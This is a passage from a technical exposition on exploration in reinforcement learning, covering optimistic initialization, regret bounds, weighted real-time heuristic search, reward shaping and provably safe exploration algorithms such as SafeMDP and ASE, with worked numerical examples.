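That overestimate comes mainly from the bonuses, which add up slowly because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. The regret over K episodes therefore grows as √K. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most √(SAH⁵K), up to constants and logarithms.

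A bonus that also takes account of how much the results vary can be smaller when they vary little, which reduces the limit to √(SAH⁴K) if K is large enough. No algorithm can do better than √(SAH³K) on every problem. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the formulas give:

| | Growth of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, bonus based on visit counts | √(SAH⁵K) | 1,410,000 |
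| Q-learning, bonus also based on variance | √(SAH⁴K) | 447,000 |
| Best possible | √(SAH³K) | 141,000 |
| Earning nothing when the maximum was available | HK | 10,000,000 |

The first formula exceeds HK until the agent has completed 20,000 episodes, so it provides no guarantee before then. All these methods also need a separate count for each state and action, whereas a neural network shares its parameters between states, and its estimates for actions the agent has never tried can stop being optimistic.

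### The best bounds of 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues report that model-based algorithms now achieve the best possible growth rate for any number of episodes. The best versions of Q-learning achieve it only after an initial period that grows in proportion to SA and a power of H. It is an open problem whether Q-learning can avoid this period while still using less memory than a model requires.

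These limits cover the worst case, in which the best action is barely better than the others and the agent needs a lot of evidence to tell them apart. In *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) proved a more detailed bound for Q-learning with count-based bonuses that accounts for how much worse each action is than the best one. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ also does not cover the unluckiest runs. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses how likely very large regret is for optimistic algorithms.

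Such proofs still usually start with optimism. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026), which covers tasks with no fixed end, first proves that the estimates are optimistic with high probability and then uses this to bound the regret.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, proved the first regret bound for classical Q-learning without optimism or bonuses in tasks with discounted rewards. Their agent explores through random choices that become rarer over time and favour actions with higher estimates. Its regret over N steps grows roughly as N^(9/10). At that rate, an agent needs about 1,000 times as many steps to halve its average loss, compared with 4 times as many when regret grows as √N. A simpler method, which only favours actions with higher estimates,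 can have regret that grows almost in proportion to N if the best action is only slightly better than the others.

### Stopping exploration sooner

An agent that must become nearly optimal may explore for longer than its users can accept. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, objects that algorithms with PAC-MDP guarantees earn little reward for a long time, and that researchers often test them with settings for which the guarantee no longer holds.

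Kawaguchi's alternative limits how optimistic the agent can be. For each action, the agent adds h imaginary results to its real ones, each the best result the action could have. After n real visits, the imaginary results have a weight of h/(n + h). With h = 8, this weight falls from 7.4% after 100 visits to 0.08% after 10,000, a factor of about 90. A bonus proportional to 1/√n would shrink only tenfold over the same period, so Kawaguchi's agent stops exploring much sooner.

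The guarantee is weaker in return, because it compares the agent only with the best policy it could calculate after h more results per action, if those results brought its model as close to the truth as possible. Suppose the robot uses h = 1 and the customer is out on the robot's first two trips down the corridor, which has a 4% chance of happening. The corridor's estimate is then (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, and the robot takes the lift permanently. One more success would raise the observed average only to 0.33, so the comparison policy takes the lift too. The robot loses 0.3 on every delivery, but this does not count as a loss under the guarantee. A larger h makes the comparison stricter and the exploration longer.

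Measured against this standard, Kawaguchi gives the following limits on the agent's loss at step t, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

small h: (S²A / (t(1−γ)³))^(1/3)

large h: √(hSA / (t(1−γ)²))

In the example with 10 states and ε = 0.1, values of h up to about 1,300 count as small. The average loss over a run shrinks at the same rates, so making it ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps if h is small and 100 times as many if h is large. The underlying theorem restricts only the number of bad steps, so these limits are more reliable for the average than for any particular step. Kawaguchi chose average loss partly because it needs no assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes. Like sample complexity, however, it adds no further penalty once the agent is in the pit.

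Kawaguchi tested the approach on a simulated car that must first drive away from its goal to gain speed. The version with h = 10 earned the most reward. An agent that chose a random action 10% of the time never reached the goal, and an agent with a PAC-MDP guarantee reached it several times but kept exploring. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the PAC-MDP algorithm worked reasonably well only when its permitted margin ε exceeded the best total reward any method achieved, which made its guarantee meaningless.

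## What to do when no optimistic estimates are available

The bounds so far require the designer to know that every initial estimate is optimistic. Often the only estimates available come from an expert or a similar task, and the designer can't be sure whether they are too high or too low. The designer can then either start from values that are optimistic for any task or use the available estimates and accept a weaker guarantee.

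### Values that are always optimistic

The designer can start every cost estimate at zero, or every Q-value at Rmax/(1−γ), where Rmax is the largest possible reward. This requires no knowledge of the task beyond the range of its rewards.

The designer may not even know the range of the rewards. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) point out in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* that optimistic initial values generally depend on the scale of the rewards, which differs from task to task. A designer who expects rewards of at most 1, with γ = 0.9, will start every estimate at 10. If some action leads to a reward of 2 on every step, its true value is 20, but the agent may never try it, in which case nothing will reveal that the designer's guess was wrong.

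Starting estimates at the maximum possible value also wastes more exploration as γ increases. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, every estimate starts at 100. If an action's true value is 5 and α = 0.1, its estimate takes 44 visits to come within 1 of the true value, even if the estimates for the next states are already correct. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) notes that starting at the upper bound may significantly increase training time.

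### What an overestimated cost still guarantees

Suppose a heuristic may exceed the true cost, but never by more than a factor w, where w is at least 1:

h₀(s) ≤ w × h*(s) for every state s

In *Weighted Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Rivera, Baier and Hernández call a heuristic *w-admissible* if it never exceeds w times the true cost of reaching a goal. In a finite problem with positive costs, any heuristic that is finite everywhere and zero at the goals is w-admissible for some w, though w may be very large.

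LRTA*'s updates preserve the inequality. Let s′ be the next state on a best route from s, and let c be the cost of getting there. When LRTA* raises h(s), it raises it to the lowest total among all the neighbours, which cannot be more than the total through s′:

new h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) ≤ c + w × h*(s′) ≤ w × [c + h*(s′)] = w × h*(s)

The third step uses the fact that w is at least 1. The argument that limited the first trip with admissible estimates now works with w × h* in place of h*, under the same conditions on the environment. Every trip therefore ends, and over n trips:

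total cost ≤ n × w × h*(start) + Σ [w × h*(s) − h₀(s)]

Eventually the robot completes a trip without changing any estimate. On that trip, each estimate is at least the cost of the next action plus the next estimate. Adding these inequalities along the route cancels all the estimates in between and leaves:

cost of the final route ≤ h(start) ≤ w × h*(start)

The same steps work if the estimates are too high by at most a fixed amount e. The update then satisfies new h(s) ≤ c + h*(s′) + e = h*(s) + e, and the final route costs at most e more than the best one. Neither derivation requires neighbouring estimates to be consistent. Shimbo and Ishida (2000), in *Towards Real-Time Search with Inadmissible Heuristics*, had already proved that LRTA* converges without assuming consistency.

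### Overpaying on every trip

Suppose a robot drives from a depot to a customer through one-way streets. The route through the market costs 1 to the market and 1 more to the customer, for a total of 2. The route over a bridge costs 1 to the bridge and 4 more to the customer, for a total of 5. The initial estimate of the remaining cost is 10 at the market and 0 everywhere else.

On the first trip, the robot compares 1 + 10 = 11 for the market with 1 + 0 = 1 for the bridge. It takes the bridge and raises the bridge's estimate to 4. On the second trip, it compares 11 with 5, takes the bridge again and raises the depot's estimate to 5. The third trip changes no estimates, so learning has stopped. Every trip from then on has a path cost of 5 instead of 2.

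This is consistent with both guarantees. The market's estimate is 10 times its true value, so w = 10 and the final route may cost up to 20. The estimate is also 9 too high, so the additive guarantee allows a cost of up to 11. The loss on each trip is 3, but the total grows without limit, reaching 3,000 after 1,000 trips.

Sending the robot through the market once at random would not help, because LRTA* never lowers estimates and 10 is already too high. An update rule that can also lower estimates would correct the estimate to 1 on the first visit, but a greedy robot would not choose to go there.

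An overestimate causes lasting harm only if it makes the best route's estimated total at least as high as another route's true total. If the market's estimate were 3.9, almost four times the true value, the robot would take the bridge once, then compare 4.9 with 5 and use the market from then on.

A designer who knows the value of w can divide every estimate by it. This makes the estimates admissible because h₀(s)/w ≤ h*(s). In the example, the market's estimate becomes 1, and the robot takes a suboptimal route only on its first trip. However, dividing by w also lowers estimates that were already accurate, which leads to more exploration elsewhere.

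### Overestimating on purpose

Sometimes learning a good route quickly matters more than eventually learning the best one. For such cases, Shimbo and Ishida (2003) proposed *weighted* real-time search, which multiplies an admissible heuristic by 1 + ε before the first trip. The derivation above applies with w = 1 + ε, so the final route costs at most ε × 100% more than the best one.

The bound doesn't explain why learning should be faster. Multiplying the initial estimates by 1 + ε makes the sum in the bound 1 + ε times larger, too. The evidence for a gain comes from experiments. In 2004, Bulitko, in *Learning for Adaptive Real-time Search*, ran several algorithms on random Eight Puzzles until they converged. With a lookahead of one move, the most successful weighted version of LRTA* had less than a quarter of the convergence cost of ordinary LRTA*, and its final routes were 20% longer than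 the best ones. (Bulitko warns that a bug in Shimbo and Ishida's code made some of their published figures wrong, and uses figures that Shimbo later recomputed.)

Bulitko's own algorithm, γ-Trap, cut the convergence cost by another factor of about seven, with final routes 44% longer than the best. It looks further and further ahead, up to a fixed depth, for a state s′ that satisfies:

γ × (cost of reaching s′) + h(s′) ≤ h(s)

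Here γ is a number up to 1 that the user chooses, not a discount factor. If the agent finds such a state, it goes there without changing its estimates. If not, it raises h(s) as far as the search justifies and steps back to its previous state instead of wandering through the area where its estimates are too low. When every move has length 1, the final route can be at most 1/γ times as long as the shortest one. The tests used γ = 0.2, which allows routes up to five times as long as the shortest, so the measured 44% was well within the limit.

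The difference was larger on the 15-puzzle, the 4 × 4 version. With room to store four million estimates, γ-Trap was the only algorithm to converge on all 100 puzzles in a standard set. Its final routes were 10% longer than the best, while those of the most successful weighted LRTA* were 5.2 times as long as the best.

### A limit on every trip

Weighting limits the agent's eventual cost, but a single trip along the way can still be very long. Shimbo and Ishida's second method is meant to control the quality of each trip. Alongside the optimistic estimate h(s), the agent stores an upper bound u(s) for each explored state, a cost at which it can certainly reach the goal from there. It gets its first useful upper bounds by solving the problem once.

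Upper bounds let an agent explore while keeping each trip within a fixed limit. An agent that has travelled a distance g and is now in state s can always finish the trip with a total length of at most g + u(s). Suppose a robot knows a route of 20 steps and may take at most 30 on any trip. After 4 steps along the route, with 16 left, it notices an unknown side street. It can go 5 steps into the street, because walking back and finishing by the known route would bring the total to 4 + 5 + 5 + 16 = 30. It then has to turn around unless it has found the goal or a better upper bound.

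This works only if the robot can go back the way it came, so Shimbo and Ishida's guarantee covers *undirected* state spaces, in which every link can be used both ways. With the one-way streets of the earlier example, the robot would have no upper bound for the market and could not include it in any budget.

The user sets a parameter, δ, that controls how much the agent explores. According to Bulitko, the algorithm keeps looking for the best route if δ is above 2, which can require an impractical amount of memory. Finding and storing good upper bounds also takes time and space.

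### Raising estimates faster

Multiplying the initial estimates by a weight w helps an agent that repeats the same trip, but it can hurt an agent that makes the trip only once. When Rivera and colleagues tested single trips on maps from the video games *Dragon Age* and *StarCraft* that the agent did not know in advance, the cost of reaching the goal increased with w. This is probably because the weight also multiplies the differences between estimates. If the estimate for a corner behind a wall was 10 too low compared with its surroundings, it becomes 10w too low, while each update still adds only the ordinary cost of an action.

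Rivera and colleagues had more success with the opposite arrangement. They left the initial estimates as they were and multiplied the action costs by w in the update, so that the agent fills in such a corner faster. They proved that the estimates stay within w times the true costs and that the agent always reaches the goal, provided the initial estimates satisfy a matching consistency condition. Average costs over 2,400 problems were:

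| Weight w | Looking at 1 state before each move | Searching 128 states at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,124,078 | 21,351 |
| 4 | 262,301 | 11,622 |
| 16 | 126,681 | 9,336 |
| 64 | 113,211 | 12,959 |

A weight of 64 weakens the guarantee on the estimates by a factor of 64, yet in the first column it reduced the actual cost by 90%. In a related algorithm that corrected up to four states at a time, however, the same weight raised the cost from 404,909 to 1,552,993. Each square on these maps has up to eight neighbours, so the program compared the inflated estimates of some neighbours with the untouched estimates of others, and sometimes moved away from the goal.

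Bulitko and Sampley (2016), in *Weighted Lateral Learning in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, combined weighting with learning from several neighbours at once. This also breaks admissibility, but they proved that the agent still reaches the goal. In a large set of tests, their method found better solutions than recent competitors and handled random errors in the heuristic better.

The agent can also estimate the heuristic's error and correct for it. An admissible heuristic never overestimates the cost, so its errors add up instead of cancelling out. With a perfect heuristic, the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost would stay constant along the best route, so the agent can detect underestimates during the search by checking whether this total rises steadily. Kiesel, Burns and Ruml (2015), in *Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search*, found that correcting this bias during the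 search can significantly reduce the total time spent planning and moving to the goal. However, a corrected estimate can exceed the true cost, which leaves the agent with only the weaker guarantees for inadmissible heuristics.

### Why optimism fades in a neural network

An optimistic estimate stored in a table stays the same until the agent tries the action. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared parameters, so training it on one state changes its outputs for others. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) illustrates this with ten small networks whose initial outputs were around 3. After training on a few data points, the networks gave very different outputs everywhere else, and nothing kept those outputs high.

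Most networks don't start with optimistic value estimates. Standard initialization gives Q-values near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. The usual remedy is to add a reward bonus in rarely visited states. But the agent receives the bonus only after visiting a state, so the bonus can lead it to return without giving it a reason to go there the first time.

Rashid and colleagues keep the optimism outside the network. Their algorithm, OPIQ, counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s,a), and adds a term that depends only on this count:

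Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting C = 1/(1−γ) makes the estimate for every untried action optimistic as long as the network's output isn't negative. With γ = 0.9 and M = 2, the extra term is 10 for an untried action, 2.5 after one visit and 0.1 after nine. The agent uses Q⁺ to choose actions, which makes it try new ones. It also uses Q⁺ for the value of the next state in its updates, which draws it back to states where it hasn't tried every action.

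For problems small enough to store the value estimates in a table, Rashid and colleagues proved that when M is at least 1, OPIQ's regret grows at the same rate as that of Q-learning with count-based bonuses. They also showed that without optimism in the choice of actions, regret can grow in proportion to time even in simple environments. For neural networks, they have only experimental results. In a maze where the agent saw an image and received a reward only at the goal, OPIQ found the goal and none of the competing methods did. Two simpler fixes, raising the network's initial outputs and subtracting a constant from every reward, barely changed how much of the maze the agent explored. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with rare rewards, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in a quarter of the usual training time, significantly more than the other methods.

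OPIQ relies on counts, which are hard to obtain when the agent sees images. It may never see exactly the same image twice, so it needs approximate counts of similar states. Using another neural network to estimate them brings back the original problem. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that such a network tends to give a bonus near zero in states very unlike those it was trained on, where the bonus should be highest. The solution was to add the output of a second, fixed random network, scaled so that a completely new state starts with a count of about 1.

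Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do without counts. They create several random networks f₁, f₂, … with fixed outputs and train a copy of each. Where the agent has little experience, the copies are still wrong, so the largest error can serve as the bonus:

b(s,a) = the largest |copyᵢ(s,a) − fᵢ(s,a)|

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c × b(s,a), where c is a constant. If the copies learned the fixed outputs directly, their errors would disappear before the agent had found out where its actions lead. Each copy instead learns from an artificial reward, f(s,a) − γf(s′,a′), using the same kind of update as the Q-values. In the discounted sum of these rewards along a path, everything but the first f(s,a) cancels, so f is the correct value function for these rewards. The copies therefore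 learn f about as fast as the agent learns its real task.

Wahab and colleagues tested this in a grid with 1,275 reachable states and no rewards. Their agent visited every state within 10,000 episodes, even with a single random network, while two methods that rely on reward bonuses soon largely stopped finding new states. On six Atari games, the differences were much smaller.

Wahab and colleagues also proved that, for any one action in any one state, a large enough c makes the initial total exceed any chosen value with high probability. At 95% probability, their formula requires at least eight random networks, so the proof doesn't cover the successful run with one, and it applies only before training starts. The bonuses shrank to zero in all their experiments, but they know of no theory that guarantees this.

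### Bounds from a set of possible models

A designer who can't estimate the Q-values may still know something about the environment, such as which squares are adjacent or the range in which a probability lies. In *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models*, van Hulst, Heemels and Antunes (2025) turn such knowledge into bounds on the Q-values. They start from a set of models that is certain to include the true one. To get an upper bound for each action, they repeat the standard update, each time using the most favourable model in the set. Using the least favourable model instead gives a lower bound.

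The delivery robot's lift always earns 0.5, and its corridor earns 1 if the customer is at home. If the designer knows only that the customer is at home for 60% to 90% of deliveries, the corridor's Q-value lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Even 0.6 beats the lift, so the robot never has to try the lift. If the range is 30% to 90%, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.9, which don't show which route is better. But 0.9 is still a valid optimistic starting value for the corridor, and a far better one than 10.

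This guarantee depends on the true model being in the set. Van Hulst and colleagues also describe a version that narrows the bounds during learning by favouring models that fit the agent's data. They note that these narrower bounds are guaranteed only in the limit, when the observed frequencies match the true probabilities. Before that, a lucky streak could lead the agent to rule out the best action.

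In tests on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which the agent slips at random, the agent knew the map and the rewards but not the probabilities of slipping. It found the best policy much faster than Q-learning with random exploration, even when it calculated the bounds only once at the start, and faster still when it updated them every 50 episodes. However, in those runs with updates the agent never tried actions that the bounds had ruled out, and the convergence theorem for updated bounds requires it to keep trying them until their values are certain. The theorems also assume that the agent visits every state infinitely often, and they do not limit its losses while it learns.

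### Supplying a heuristic through the rewards

Programmers often give an agent extra rewards for progress towards its goal, a practice called *reward shaping*. Careless extra rewards can change which policy is best. An agent that earns a reward for each step towards the goal might walk back and forth to collect it repeatedly. *Potential-based* shaping avoids this by assigning a potential Φ(s) to every state and adding the discounted change in potential to each reward:

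extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any loop gives back whatever it gained, so the best policy stays the same.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that this has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and leaving the rewards unchanged. In the first delivery example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the optimistic robot's first trips lowered the lift's estimate from 1 to 0.75 and the corridor's from 1 to 0.95. Suppose the robot instead starts every estimate at 0, and the potential is 1 at the junction and in the hall. Taking the lift now earns 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.25. Taking the corridor earns 0 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which lowers its estimate from 0 to −0.05. Both estimates change by the same amounts as before, so the robot makes the same choices.

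A search heuristic h can be added to any standard Q-learning program by setting the shaping potential to Φ(s) = −h(s). Whether the agent is optimistic depends on the sum of its initial Q-values and the potential, so a designer has to check the two together. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even a perfect potential, Φ = V*, can fail. In a 25 × 25 grid, agents that started with all Q-values at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 1 had overestimates too large to correct in that time, and those that started at −1 tended to repeat whichever poor action they had tried first.

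Initial estimates of 0 converged quickly but took a long time to become stable. Very slightly pessimistic estimates did best, because the first good action the agent tried in a state immediately looked better than all the others. A small error does no harm if it is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, as with the market estimate of 3.9. A designer who relies on this has to know the true values almost exactly.

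Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant that cancels the effect of the initial Q-values. This is easier than changing the initial outputs of a neural network. But states that end an episode must keep a potential of zero, or the best policy could change. The shift therefore creates an artificial jump in potential at the end of each episode. Depending on the sign of this jump, the agent may try to end the episode anywhere it can, or avoid every ending, including the goal.

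Shaping also works with R-MAX, an algorithm that treats every action as excellent until the agent has tried it often enough. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) adapted shaping to algorithms that learn a model. When R-MAX is used with shaping, it needs an admissible potential, and *Learning Shaping Rewards in Model based RL* describes how to get one without prior knowledge. The agent calculates the potential while it learns, assuming that every unexplored part of the environment is free of obstacles. The resulting potential is optimistic, like Eight Puzzle heuristics that drop a rule, and it improves as the agent discovers walls.

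A heuristic that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a heuristic value h(s) in place of the long-term values, so that the agent can learn over a shorter horizon. An imperfect heuristic introduces an error, which is much smaller if the heuristic is *improvable*, meaning that in every state some action satisfies:

R(s,a) + γ × (average of h(s′)) ≥ h(s)

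For the delivery robot, values of 0.7 at the junction and 0.8 in the hall pass this test, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 is above 0.7 and the last step from the hall earns 1, which is above 0.8. Applying the condition repeatedly shows that an improvable heuristic never exceeds the true value. As an initial Q-value, it would be pessimistic wherever it is not exact.

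## Widening a set of actions known to be safe

An optimistic agent learns that an action is bad by taking it, and that action could be fatal. If even one such mistake is unacceptable, the agent has to treat every unfamiliar state as dangerous until it has evidence that the state is safe. It can start in a small area that someone has already checked, measure how safety varies there, and move outwards only as far as the measurements justify.

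*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm of this kind, called SafeMDP. Each action has a fixed result that the agent knows in advance. The agent doesn't know the *safety value* r(s) of each state, and it must never enter a state whose value is below a threshold h. It can measure a state's value only by visiting that state, and each measurement has some random error.

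### How SafeMDP admits a new state

The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. **Estimate.** A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which nearby states tend to have similar values, gives each state an estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s). The standard deviation is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The confidence limits are l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s) and u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s), where β sets how cautious the agent is. The algorithm keeps the tightest limits found so far.

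2. **Test for safety.** A state s passes if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies:

   l(s′) − L × d(s,s′) ≥ h

Here d is the distance between the two states, and L, the *Lipschitz constant*, is the most the safety value can change per unit of distance.

3. **Test for a way in and a way out.** One action must lead to s from the current safe set, and a path must lead back to that set through states that pass the safety test.

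4. **Choose where to measure.** An *expander* is a state in the safe set where a measurement as high as u(s) would let at least one new state pass the safety test. The agent picks the expander with the widest confidence interval, takes the shortest safe path there and measures.

Suppose a robot is exploring a warehouse and needs a floor that can bear 400 kg. The floor's strength changes by at most 100 kg from one square to the next. Four squares lie in a row in the order C, A, B, D, and the robot has visited only A and B. It estimates that both can bear 600 kg, but it has measured A more often, so its interval is 600 ± 50 kg for A and 600 ± 150 kg for B.

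| Square | Strength guaranteed by A | Strength guaranteed by B | Safe for the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 550 − 100 = 450 | 450 − 200 = 250 | Yes |
| D | 550 − 200 = 350 | 450 − 100 = 350 | Not yet |

The robot may enter C but not D, although the squares next to them have the same estimate. B is an expander, because a strength of 750 there would guarantee 650 at D. If a second measurement narrows B's interval to 600 ± 80, its lower limit rises to 520, which guarantees 420 at D, so the robot may enter. But if D were at the bottom of a step that the robot could descend but not climb, the robot could not enter D until it had found another safe way back.

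The fourth step differs from ordinary optimism, which sends the agent wherever reward looks highest. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that optimism alone is not enough under safety constraints, because the permitted set may never grow enough to include the best solution. The algorithm must therefore make the agent collect evidence at the edge of the set, even if it earns no reward there.

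### The theorem and the Mars test

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state an agent running SafeMDP ever enters is safe. They also proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of measurements the agent has certified every state it could safely reach if it knew the safety values to within ε. Halving ε makes the limit on the number of measurements at least four times larger.

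The theorem requires a safe starting set in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A single state is enough if some action leaves the agent where it is. The designer must know L and a bound B on how irregular the safety function is, and the measurement errors must be bounded and average out to zero. The confidence limits then use:

β = 2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of measurements and γₜ (not a discount factor) is the most that t measurements could reveal about the safety function.

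SafeMDP's guarantee covers the whole run, whereas the planner by Moldovan and Abbeel allows a new risk with each plan. SafeMDP also needs less computation because it checks separately whether a state is safe and whether the agent can return from it, while their planner solves a large optimisation problem at every step.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, divided into squares of 1 m. The simulated rover could climb slopes of 30°, but they set the limit at 25°, so that a one-metre step could rise by at most 47 cm. They ran several versions for 525 iterations each, or until the rover attempted an unsafe action:

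| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Safely explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach |
| No expanders: measures the most uncertain safe step | Safe, but explored only a small part of that area |
| No test for a way back | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

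These results are good evidence for combining the tests, but they don't test the theorem. With δ = 0.05 and 525 measurements, the formula for β puts the limits at least 488 standard deviations from the estimate, even if γₜ is only 1. With limits that wide, the rover would hardly move. The experiment instead fixed β at 2, which puts the limits 1.4 standard deviations from the estimate. A normally distributed value has about an 8% chance of lying below the lower limit. Turchetta and colleagues say that this setting aims for safety at each iteration, not over the whole run. They also judged new states directly by the model's lower limits and used L only to find expanders.

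NIPS (2016) accepted the paper and put its anonymous reviews online. One reviewer objected that designers rarely know L. A cautious, high guess slows exploration. In the warehouse, an L of 200 kg per square would reduce C's guaranteed strength to 350 kg and keep the robot out. With an L of 50, D would pass with a guaranteed strength of 450 kg, although its true strength could be as low as 350 kg. The reviewer added that L is often infinite, for example where a robot can hit an obstacle, because safety changes abruptly there.

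### When the agent cannot be sure where an action leads

SafeMDP assumes that each action has a known, fixed result, which suits movement on a map better than on a slippery slope. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops the requirement that the agent know where actions lead, but still requires each action to have a fixed result. Its safety guarantee is certain, not just probable, as long as the assumed smoothness holds.

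Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow actions to have random outcomes with known probabilities. A rover that may skid, for example, needs a safe way back from every square where it could end up. A state passes their return test if some action there has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states that pass. Removing a state that fails can make others that relied on it fail too, so the algorithm repeats the test until no more states fail. This is impractical in continuous spaces, so there Shinde and colleagues drop the return test, and with it the guarantee that the agent can finish its task.

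Vignola and colleagues handle continuous spaces by drawing many possible models of the environment at random and accepting a policy only if its expected safety cost stays within a tightened limit in all of them. Their guarantee covers only the expected cost in each episode, and it holds only if there are enough draws for one of them to be close to the true environment. With a model-error bound of B = 2 and a 5% risk of failure, their formula gives at least 8,900 draws for a four-dimensional state and at least 27 million for an eight-dimensional one. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

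### Practising on similar actions

SafeMDP collects evidence wherever doing so could enlarge the safe set, even if the new states are useless for the task. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) instead directs exploration toward a goal.

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) combined this focus with a setting where actions have random results whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. They compare their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), to a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

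The agent knows all rewards in advance, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It has to learn which harmless-looking actions make danger unavoidable later, such as a step that makes a tightrope walker lose balance and then fall. A set of state-action pairs is safe here if none has a negative reward and, for every state an action in the set could lead to, the set also contains an action for that state.

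The designer supplies the analogies. For any two actions, a function matches each result of one with a result of the other, and a number Δ limits how much their probabilities differ:

Σ |T(s′|s,a) − T(match of s′|s̃,ã)| ≤ Δ, summed over the possible next states s′

Two jumps from similar ground could be analogous even though they land in different places, because "two squares to the right" means the same thing for both. Evidence from one jump then narrows the confidence intervals for the other.

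Because even one fall is unacceptable, the agent must be able to rule out falling entirely. No number of successful jumps can do this if falls can be arbitrarily rare, so ASE needs a known number τ such that every possible result of an action has a probability of at least τ. If τ = 0.1 and a jump could end in a fall, the robot would have less than a 1% chance of making that jump 44 times without falling.

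ASE first computes the policy that would be best under the most favourable model consistent with its data. If every action this policy might use is in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent finds the policy's actions that lie just outside the safe set and tries analogous actions inside it. Once it has established that the policy is safe, it returns to the policy's route and follows it. If the data show that the policy is worse than it first appeared, the agent computes a new one without having to establish that the rest of the old one is safe.

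Roderick and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ASE never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and that it is PAC-MDP when compared with the best *safe* policy. Their limit on the number of bad steps is very loose, as they acknowledge. In the earlier example with 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this limit allows for at least 90 million tries of each action, before multiplying by a constant factor. The limit is loose partly because the agent may have to cross the whole safe set to try one informative action.

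The hardest assumption to check is that any safe action at the edge of the current set has a return path on which every action closely resembles one already in the set. If this doesn't hold, the agent could stop expanding the set and keep a poor policy forever.

They tested ASE in a grid with five islands of safe squares among dangerous ones, and in a simple platform game where a bad jump dooms the agent. The average numbers of unsafe states each method entered were:

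| Method | Grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE (optimistic, plans with the most favourable plausible model) | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| Greedy with random picks | 915 | 768 |
| ASE and other methods restricted to the safe set | 0 | 0 |

All the methods used the analogies, so the unsafe ones failed despite having the same prior knowledge. Roderick and colleagues found no existing algorithm with both of ASE's guarantees, so for comparison they built safe versions of R-MAX and random exploration, and a version of ASE that expands in every direction. ASE took far fewer suboptimal actions than any of these before it converged. The zeros show that all the safe methods worked when the analogies were correct, but someone had to supply them.

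### The faster method of September 2026

A Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of all the measurements within a distance λ of each state. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps running totals for every square of the map. A new measurement changes only the totals nearby, so the time per update doesn't grow as measurements accumulate.

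They keep SafeMDP's tests for safety, reachability and return, and its known, fixed transitions. They no longer need the bound B on irregularity, but the designer must still know L, which now has to hold for the rewards as well as the safety values. If all measurements within λ count equally and there are n of them, the average is off by at most:

Lλ + (σ/n) × √(1 + n) × √(2 ln(2S√(1 + n)/δ))

where σ describes the size of the measurement errors and S is the number of states. In their test on a 20 × 20 grid, with L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred.

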